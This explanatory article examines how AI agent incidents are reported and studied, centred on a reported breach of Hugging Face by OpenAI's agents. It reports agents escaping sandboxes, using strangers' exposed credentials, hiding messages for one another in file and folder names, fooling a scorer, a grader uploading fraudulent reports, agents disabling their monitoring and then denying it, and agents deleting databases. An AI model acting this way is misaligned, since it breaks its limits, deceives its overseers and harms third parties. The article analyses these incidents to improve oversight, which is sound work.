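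Californians may learn of an incident much later than the state does, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature once a year, starting on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that this report will be anonymised and aggregated. An incident that a developer reports in January 2027 might not appear, even anonymously, until January 2028.

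### Did OpenAI have to report the July breach?

OpenAI chose to publish its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that it arguably had no legal duty to do so. Their analysis, from the Institute for Law and AI, covers SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. All three define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

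1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

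Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. Even if the agents had also copied OpenAI's model weights, the first category would have required a report only if this had caused death or injury.

An incident must meet several conditions to fall in the fourth category. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The evidence of deception is stronger now that METR and Redwood Research have found agents trying to fool a scorer and falsifying their own records. The condition about tests is also arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking against a set target and did not intend an attack on a real company.

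Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries far from the mass casualties the law is aimed at. An agent that can break into a company unaided could presumably do more harm elsewhere, but they point out that most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the harm it could do.

They also object that the test is circular. A company has to know whether its model was deceptive and whether the danger has grown before it knows whether to report, but reports are required largely to help find this out. The categories based on death or huge losses add little for a different reason, which is that a government would usually hear about 50 deaths without a reporting law. An agent's unauthorised access to a server may injure nobody and cost little, but still be the best available warning that the developer's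 controls don't work.

The other laws might not have required a report either. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. The EU's code of practice mentions cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, so a regulator might decide that the exemption does not apply.

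Under the GDPR, the duty to report would have fallen on Hugging Face, and only if the agents had reached personal data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

California sued OpenAI in November under broader laws, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state is seeking court-ordered changes at OpenAI and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. By comparison, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, according to CalMatters (2025). No court has ruled on the claims.

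If Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint is accurate, California's investigation found far more losses of control than OpenAI had made public. Bonta complained that OpenAI had not provided detailed information about dozens of the other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*).

On 4 September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the leading AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify, KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. They also wanted government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

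### A breach reported in Spain

In September 2026 the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out by an AI agent. The attack was on a live system, and an outsider apparently used the agent as a tool. The notification was made under an older law and did not depend on any argument about deception or catastrophe.

According to the organisation that reported the breach, the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for vulnerabilities on its own, found one, and was able to change personal data and view invoices.

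The AEPD had received the notification but had not yet analysed the details, which came from the affected organisation, EFE's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026) reported. The AEPD named neither the organisation nor the model, according to Reuters' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*. The published accounts don't explain how the organisation knew that an agent, rather than a person with ordinary hacking tools, was responsible. The agency warned that one case doesn't show a trend, and that the use of a particular model doesn't mean its developer had been hacked.

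The GDPR applied to this case because someone without permission accessed and changed personal data. The organisation therefore had to consider reporting it, even if it knew nothing about AI agents. The GDPR also covers accidents, including accidental loss of data. If PocketOS had held European drivers' bookings, the deletion of its database could have been a reportable breach, although no attacker was involved. SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was injured and the agent wasn't deceiving its developer.

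The GDPR has its own gaps. The Medicare agent apparently opened no patient's record, so a law about personal data would probably not have covered the incident. The organisation that holds the data also has to notice a breach before it can report it, and none of the organisations in the Indian advisory did.

Organisations that notify the regulator don't always tell the people affected. In its report for December 2025, the AEPD counted 174 notifications from organisations that had told the people affected or planned to, and 45 from organisations that did not intend to.

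### What a useful report contains

Arnold and Llerena write that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. That would establish that something happened at Hugging Face, but it wouldn't help another developer prevent a repeat. Ezell and colleagues propose three kinds of information that a report on an agent should contain:

- the relevant parts of the activity log, with private details removed, showing the agent's instructions, what it read and what it did;
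- the exact model and system version, with settings that would let an investigator reproduce the run;
- the tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do and what access they required.

For the PocketOS deletion, this would mean the task Crane set, the file containing the token, the token's permissions, the deletion command and the versions of Cursor and Claude. The agent's reasoning before the command would be more useful than the confession it wrote afterwards, though Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

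No single company had all of this. Railway knew the token's permissions, Crane had the conversation, and the companies behind Cursor and Claude had the details of their own systems. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and operators to keep fuller records and give them to investigators on request. These would include complete logs, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after the incident.

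The email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why a summary isn't enough. The public advisories didn't include the prompts or the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions hidden in the email for a genuine request or recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. A mistake would call for better ways of separating trusted instructions from untrusted text, while obeying despite suspicion would suggest a fault in how the model weighs them.

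Public accounts usually leave this material out because logs can contain customers' private messages and a system prompt may be a trade secret. Companies also worry about liability, and no secure channel exists for sharing such records widely. The logs may also not exist by the time anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. The median incident in Manifold Security's ledger took 70 days to become public. Under the 30-day default, the logs of that incident would have been deleted 40 days before the news came out, unless someone inside had already saved them.

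Arnold and Llerena would also ask how long the company took to detect the breach, how quickly it told those affected, how it planned to restart testing and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A mandatory question about earlier incidents might have revealed sooner what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May and June.

### Aviation, railways and hospitals

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. It finds that a reporting system can aim to help an industry learn or to hold companies responsible, but seldom does both well. People tell a regulator less if it might fine them for what they report.

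US aviation separates mandatory reporting from voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Pilots, mechanics and others can also send voluntary reports to a system run by NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received over two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that weren't found through other sources.

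The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but it was less successful. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI would be closer to rail than to aviation, since AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI.

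Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

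Vague rules encourage similar avoidance. When US car safety rules were unclear about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had denied. Arnold and Llerena's own proposal also has this difficulty. It would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a failure of safety measures, and a company could argue for months about what it had expected. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency define the terms more precisely and update them.

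A narrower trigger would be harder to dispute. A law could require a report whenever an agent enters or changes someone else's system without permission, regardless of the damage or the agent's motives. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach and the Medicare portal incident, but not an agent that wiped its own user's files.

### Near misses and too many reports

If a law requires reports only of incidents that cause harm, most of the incidents people could learn from go unreported. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The proportions may differ for agents, but a rule that requires reports only after serious injury would probably miss nearly everything they do wrong.

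Including everything has a drawback too. If a regulator received individual reports on 20,000 episodes like those in the Axios figure and spent half an hour on each, it would need 10,000 hours, or almost five years of one person's working time. Most of that time would go to reports of failed attempts to escape a sandbox.

The number of breach notifications a regulator handles can grow quickly. Spain's data protection agency received 3,030 in the first half of 2026, more than the 2,765 it received in all of 2025 (AEPD, 2026). The total includes some updates to earlier notifications and doesn't show how many involved AI.

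Those updates let an organisation send a short notice first and the details later, which is sensible. Wei and Heim suggest the same for severe AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine less urgent events into periodic reports, which should suit near misses. A quarterly table could give regulators the number of runs a developer searched, which incident registries lack, and the number that contained an escape attempt. But regulators could miss an unusual case among thousands of ordinary ones, so a developer would still need to describe the strangest near misses individually.

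Confidentiality makes companies more willing to supply such details, but it also limits who can learn from them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what agencies can share, because a state office may lack the expertise or authority to act on a warning. They also credit outside researchers, including employees of rival companies, with much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face breach. Those researchers could contribute because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published some information about it. A regulator could publish an incident's technical cause while keeping customers' data and unpatched security holes private, though with so few leading developers, readers might well guess which company was involved.

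### The incentive not to look

Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI has to answer for that number partly because it counted the incidents. A rival that never searched its logs would have no number to give investigators, even if its agents had behaved worse.

Fear of lawsuits affects reporting in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court. They also cite research suggesting that companies may keep fewer records if they expect to be sued over them. An AI developer that kept fewer records would make its own log reviews less effective.

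The risk of punishment may be smaller than companies fear. The AEPD referred only 11 of the 2,765 breach notifications it received in 2025 for investigation, or 0.4%, according to apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025*. The California suit is a more alarming precedent, but companies could take it as a reason to disclose either more or less. Bonta objects to both the failures and what OpenAI withheld, so fuller disclosure might have helped the company.

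Legal protection for people who report could make them less afraid to do so, but protection that is too broad would let a careless developer escape responsibility by filing a report. Wei and Heim note that specialists broadly agree on protecting reports of near misses, where nobody was harmed. Protection is harder to justify when there is a victim, such as the owner of a hacked server, who may want compensation.

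Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments, because a company that has to report only what an assessment finds can benefit from a careless one. The same reasoning applies to logs. A law could require developers to keep records of every test in which an agent had internet access and to search them within, say, 30 days. A developer that skipped the search would then break the law even if it had no incidents to report. An outsider would have to check how thorough the search was, perhaps by repeating it on a sample of the records.

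## Whether small incidents foretell large ones

Collecting near misses is worth the effort mainly if small incidents help people prevent large ones. A precursor is an earlier, smaller event that shares a cause with a later, larger one, so removing that cause could prevent both. Coming first isn't enough to make a small incident a precursor, because agents fail so often that some minor failure will have preceded any major one.

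The Replit deletion happened a year before the Hugging Face intrusion but was hardly a precursor to it. Replit's agent wiped a customer's database during ordinary work, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of a test to fool a scorer. Separating Replit's databases would not have helped prevent the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, gave the best-known argument for watching small accidents in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. A worker who slips on an oily floor may get up unhurt or fracture his skull, depending largely on luck. Cleaning the floor prevents both outcomes, and because harmless slips are so much more common, people can notice the oil long before anyone is badly hurt.

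The safety consultant Fred Manuele objected in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original records are missing. He also cited US insurance data in which claims for low-cost injuries had fallen much faster than claims for expensive ones. If all injuries had the same causes, both kinds of claim should have fallen at similar rates.

Industrial disasters are a more serious problem for the ratio. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control. A drop in slips and cuts gave little indication of whether a tower would overfill with fuel.

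The ratio would be just as unreliable for agents. If 20,000 of the episodes that Axios reported in September were harmless, Heinrich's numbers would imply about 67 major incidents. But those episodes ranged from failed sandbox escapes to odd messages between agents, and there is no reason to expect one ratio to fit them all.

### Counting events on the same path

Nuclear regulators kept trying to learn from small events but became stricter about which ones count. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. Little damage followed because the reactor was running at low power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor was near full power, the operators took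 more than two hours to close off the valve, and much of the core melted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to find such precursors since 1979. For each event, its analysts identify the safeguards that were still in place to prevent damage to the reactor core and estimate the chance that those would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor only if that chance was at least one in a million, so injuries such as a worker's broken ankle don't count, however many there are. The programme classes a precursor as significant if the chance was at least one in 1,000.

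The same method could rank agents' near misses. For example, a coding agent might read a token that can delete a live database but finish its task without using it. If, hypothetically, agents in that position sent a deletion command once in 100 times and the backups failed once in ten, this near miss would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing permanent loss. If the same agent put an email in the wrong folder, that mistake would have had almost no chance of causing permanent loss.

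Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Nuclear analysts also have to allow for linked failures, but an AI agent can link them in a way that plant equipment can't, because an agent blocked by one safeguard may start testing the others.

### The chain from May to July

Small incidents preceded a larger one in OpenAI's training runs. The company's technical report traces the first to 8 May, four days before the first message between agents. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it had no internet access. It tried to make the shared software server fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On 13 May another agent, whose run did allow web access, searched for a missing file using a Hugging Face login token that someone had left exposed. In July, agents combined the two methods. They got out through the server and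 used exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face.

OpenAI gives an example of how training rewarded such behaviour. One agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights. It used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward.

These events are good candidates for precursors. The agents faced tasks they couldn't complete as intended, found a tool nobody had meant them to use, and sometimes earned a reward for using it. The research model behind most of the July attack was being trained while this was happening. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) as of security.

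The repository that agents created on Hugging Face on 26 May is harder to classify, because OpenAI found no link between it and the July attack. The two events could still share a cause, even if the first did not lead to the second. In both, agents used strangers' exposed tokens without permission. If the models had learned to do this in training, the earlier event was a precursor.

Even so, a simple count would have given no warning, because the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the research model's training while the more serious kinds rose sharply.

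All the deletions happened in customer use. The one at PocketOS has the most in common with the July attack, because the agent there also used a token that nobody had given it for the task. A reviewer who filed the case under "deleted databases" would have missed the agent's use of the token. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes how aviation investigators avoid this by classifying causes at four levels: the unsafe act, its preconditions, its supervision and the organisation around it. Deleting a database and attacking a website look like unrelated acts, but they shared a precondition, since both agents could reach credentials that their tasks didn't require.

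This doesn't make the PocketOS incident an early stage of the July attack, because the two involved different developers' models and nobody has shown that the models learned the habit in the same way.

If investigators traced back several large agent incidents and usually found nothing earlier on the same path, that would count against the claim that small incidents share causes with large ones. The Hugging Face case alone is a weak test because its investigators already knew what to look for. A more convincing test would be to rank today's near misses by path and check in two years which kinds had grown. This would require a steady supply of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

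### Repairs follow the failures people see

Suppose an agent has two faults. One makes it delete files and the other makes it copy files to a public website. Each fault causes 20 equally harmful failures a month, and the developer repairs a fault after five reports of it. The only difference is that users notice half of the deletions and 1% of the leaks.

| | Deletions | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a month | 20 | 20 |
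| Share noticed | 50% | 1% |
| Reports a month | 10 | 0.2 |
| Average wait for five reports | 2 weeks | 25 months |
| Average number of failures by then | 10 | 500 |

After the developer repairs the first fault, reports fall by 98%, but failures fall only by half. There is then a 30% chance that nobody reports anything for the next six months, during which the agent leaks files about 120 times. If use grows tenfold after that, reports start arriving at two a month, and the agent appears to have developed a new problem.

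Similarly, when OpenAI repaired its server in early July, it dealt with the takeover that responders had noticed but did not stop the agents from leaving one another messages. The agents had been leaving them in files, and after the rebuild they put them in folder names.

The log reviews turned up older failures that nobody had fixed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models in OpenAI's runs uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites in October 2025 and January 2026, either to have something to cite or to run an image search they couldn't otherwise run. Much the same problem probably led OpenAI's agents to post ChatGPT users' images to hosting sites and customers' agents to put company screenshots on GitHub. The agents needed to make a file available and had no approved way to do it.

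A good record isn't always misleading in this way, because some repairs also prevent failures nobody has noticed. OpenAI's new design bars high-risk research runs from the internet, including by indirect routes, and puts them behind two separate layers of network controls. If the barriers hold, they stop a leak whether or not anyone has reported one before. Replit's narrower fix also prevents some failures that could go unnoticed, such as an agent changing a customer's phone number in the live database.

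The selective repair argument would be weaker if thorough searches of customers' logs found the same mix of failures that customers report. The published reviews of tests and training runs can't provide that comparison, because agents in those settings have few personal files to delete.

### When one incident outweighs the rest

Sometimes a single disaster accounts for most of the total harm. One way to describe this is a power law, in which the share of incidents larger than some size x falls as x grows:

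**share of incidents larger than x = (x / m)^(−α)**

Here m is the smallest size counted, and the exponent α sets how quickly large incidents become rare. Among n incidents, the expected number larger than x is n(x/m)^(−α). The typical largest incident is roughly the size at which this number equals one, which is m × n^(1/α). It grows with the number of incidents as follows, measured in multiples of m:

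| Number of incidents | Typical largest, α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 19,000 |

With ten times as many incidents, the largest is typically about three times as large if α is 2 and ten times as large if α is 1, even if the agents have not become worse. The actual largest incident can also be far from typical. If α is 1, there is about a 10% chance that it will be more than ten times the size in the table.

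A power law would also restore a version of Heinrich's ratio. If α were 1, incidents ten times as large would always be ten times as rare, so a count of small incidents could be used to estimate the number of large ones. It could not be used to predict when the next large one would happen. If sizes are independent, a month of small incidents is no more likely to come before a disaster than any other month with the same number of incidents.

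Two studies of data breaches, neither about AI agents, disagree about how breach sizes are distributed. Maillart and Sornette, in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), estimated a power-law exponent of about 0.7 for the number of identities lost per breach. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), found that breach sizes were described well by a lognormal curve, under which very large breaches are rarer.

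The main collections of agent incidents can't be used to estimate α. Kumar and colleagues recorded bands of financial loss in the Agent Incident Registry but excluded them from the analysis because too few sources gave the information. METR graded each of the 44 incidents on its list in four tiers for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived. The tiers rank the incidents but don't measure how much worse one was than another.

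Estimating α reliably would take a fairly large set of incidents, even if their losses had been measured. If the true α were 1, the usual estimate from 20 incidents could easily fall anywhere between 0.56 and 1.44. With ten times as many incidents, the largest would be 60 times bigger if α were 0.56, but five times bigger if α were 1.44.

Some failures can do only a limited amount of harm. An agent that deletes a home directory can't destroy more than the disk holds, and backups reduced the permanent loss at PocketOS to little or nothing. Better permissions and backups can lower the limit further. Break-ins are different because each stolen credential can open another system, so the damage can grow in proportion to what the agents have already taken. Processes that grow this way often produce heavy tails, in which a few incidents are far larger than the rest. In July, agents went from a few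 exposed tokens to 41 servers in about three days, though they stopped, or something stopped them, well short of what they might have reached.

The many minor cases and few serious ones in the log reviews fit many lopsided distributions equally well, including a power law. If the number of incidents grew a hundredfold and the largest one stayed about the same size, a heavy tail with α near 1 would look very unlikely.

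### How warnings come to seem normal

After the Davis-Besse event, an engineer at the company that built the reactors there and at Three Mile Island understood the warning and wrote a memo urging clearer instructions to operators about emergency cooling. The company had not sent out those instructions when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a longer series of warnings in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers expected the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets to stay intact, but after the second flight, in 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded one. The shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made the next case easier to accept. On a cold morning in January 1986 a seal failed, and seven astronauts died.

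Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People gradually come to treat something unexpected as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. In her account, the engineers and managers had largely followed the rules rather than recklessly breaking them, which makes the process hard to notice from inside.

AISI's tests are the closest match among the agent cases, because AISI accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and kept accepting it as the models improved.

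OpenAI's case is less clear. The advice of 27 June to let the test run on and the restart of 7 July both look like steps in such a process. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters report, five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's executives and board. Some of them also said researchers often changed internal testing tools without rigorously checking the security of each change. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth first, and his office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape, though no court has ruled on this.

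But normalisation takes repetition, and the public record from May to July consists mostly of a few decisions by different people. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so they can't have grown used to it. Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" fits better. It describes how dividing work among teams keeps each from seeing the whole picture. OpenAI would need stricter rules about when to stop if its staff had become too comfortable with bad signs, but if the signs never reached the right people, it would need a better way of passing them on.

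Internal records could help distinguish between the two explanations. Normalisation would be more likely if staff cited the last harmless alert each time they made a series of decisions. It would be less likely if the records showed that staff usually stopped a test when they saw agents communicating, and that June was an exception.

### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI acted on some warnings. It once paused an internal deployment of a model to build new safeguards. The blogger thezvi praised this decision in *openai shares some alignment problems*, but he doubted that monitoring alone would keep working as models got better at evading it.

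The July breach produced a much broader response. In August OpenAI paused the training of Astra, its next major model, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Altman said he thought it was "a good time to slow down" and that unreleased models showed varying degrees of misalignment. Axios reported that OpenAI was still delaying Astra's release when it published its technical report on 26 August. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI later decided not to release the next version, which hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks.

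The effect of the pauses depends on what OpenAI did during them. In August, the company moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work, according to a source cited by Mediafax. It also planned thresholds at which staff must contain a model, correct it during training or fix the problem before the next run. Setting thresholds in advance is a sensible defence against normalisation, because staff don't have to decide each time whether a warning sign is serious enough to act on. However, this works only if nobody quietly raises the thresholds after a few harmless alerts.

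Fried and Sabin reported that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents, but Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both missing controls and models that had improved faster than expected. The 20 September case supports his point about the models, because a research model got around network filters after two months of security work.

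### Outside reviews and governments

Outsiders also tested OpenAI's new defences. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, so this one was not purely a response to what happened in July.

OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors came on 16 November, the day California sued. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence. They can report what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell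 short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

That restriction matters for warnings that people saw but did not act on. Training data can show when a model began to misbehave, but talking to the person on call may be the only way to learn why a test kept running. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

Governments mostly asked for information or made new commitments. Fifteen US states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. METR's president Chris Painter gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, ITPro reported. The leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory tests before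 release and a legal ban on models that fail them. None of these steps would directly stop an agent in a training run, though outside scrutiny may make it harder for a company to let a known problem continue.

### Whether similar incidents continued

Similar but smaller incidents continued. The next incident on OpenAI's list, after the training run of 20 September, was on 6 October, when a model that OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation, Forlini reported. Later that month the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA. The scripts for copying email followed in the autumn.

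The grader's case is the most worrying of these for anyone hoping to catch precursors, because OpenAI relies on graders to spot misbehaviour in other models. On 21 October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it. None of the 44 incidents on METR's list, most of which were collected before the summer, involved an agent taking effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs.

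This could be a real escalation, or it could appear so because METR's list is a small selection and OpenAI began publishing far more in September.

Total counts don't show whether agents became worse either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tracks publicly reported loss-of-control incidents. According to Hindustan Times, it counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. If both are 30-day averages, the difference is about 24 incidents, roughly what chance alone would produce. The later figure also includes the weeks when the Hugging Face attack was in the news and people had most reason to report what they saw.

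It is too early to conclude that the response prevented another large breach. The median disclosure lag is 70 days or more, so many incidents from the autumn would still be unknown in December. If breaches on that scale happen about once a year, there is roughly a 66% chance of none in the five months after July even if nothing has changed. OpenAI could learn more from the smaller events. It has records from before July and now monitors its training and tests. It could use the same method to search equal numbers of comparable runs from May and November for agents that looked for unauthorised credentials or left messages for one another. If this behaviour was as common in November as in May, or more so, the causes of the July attack are probably still present.
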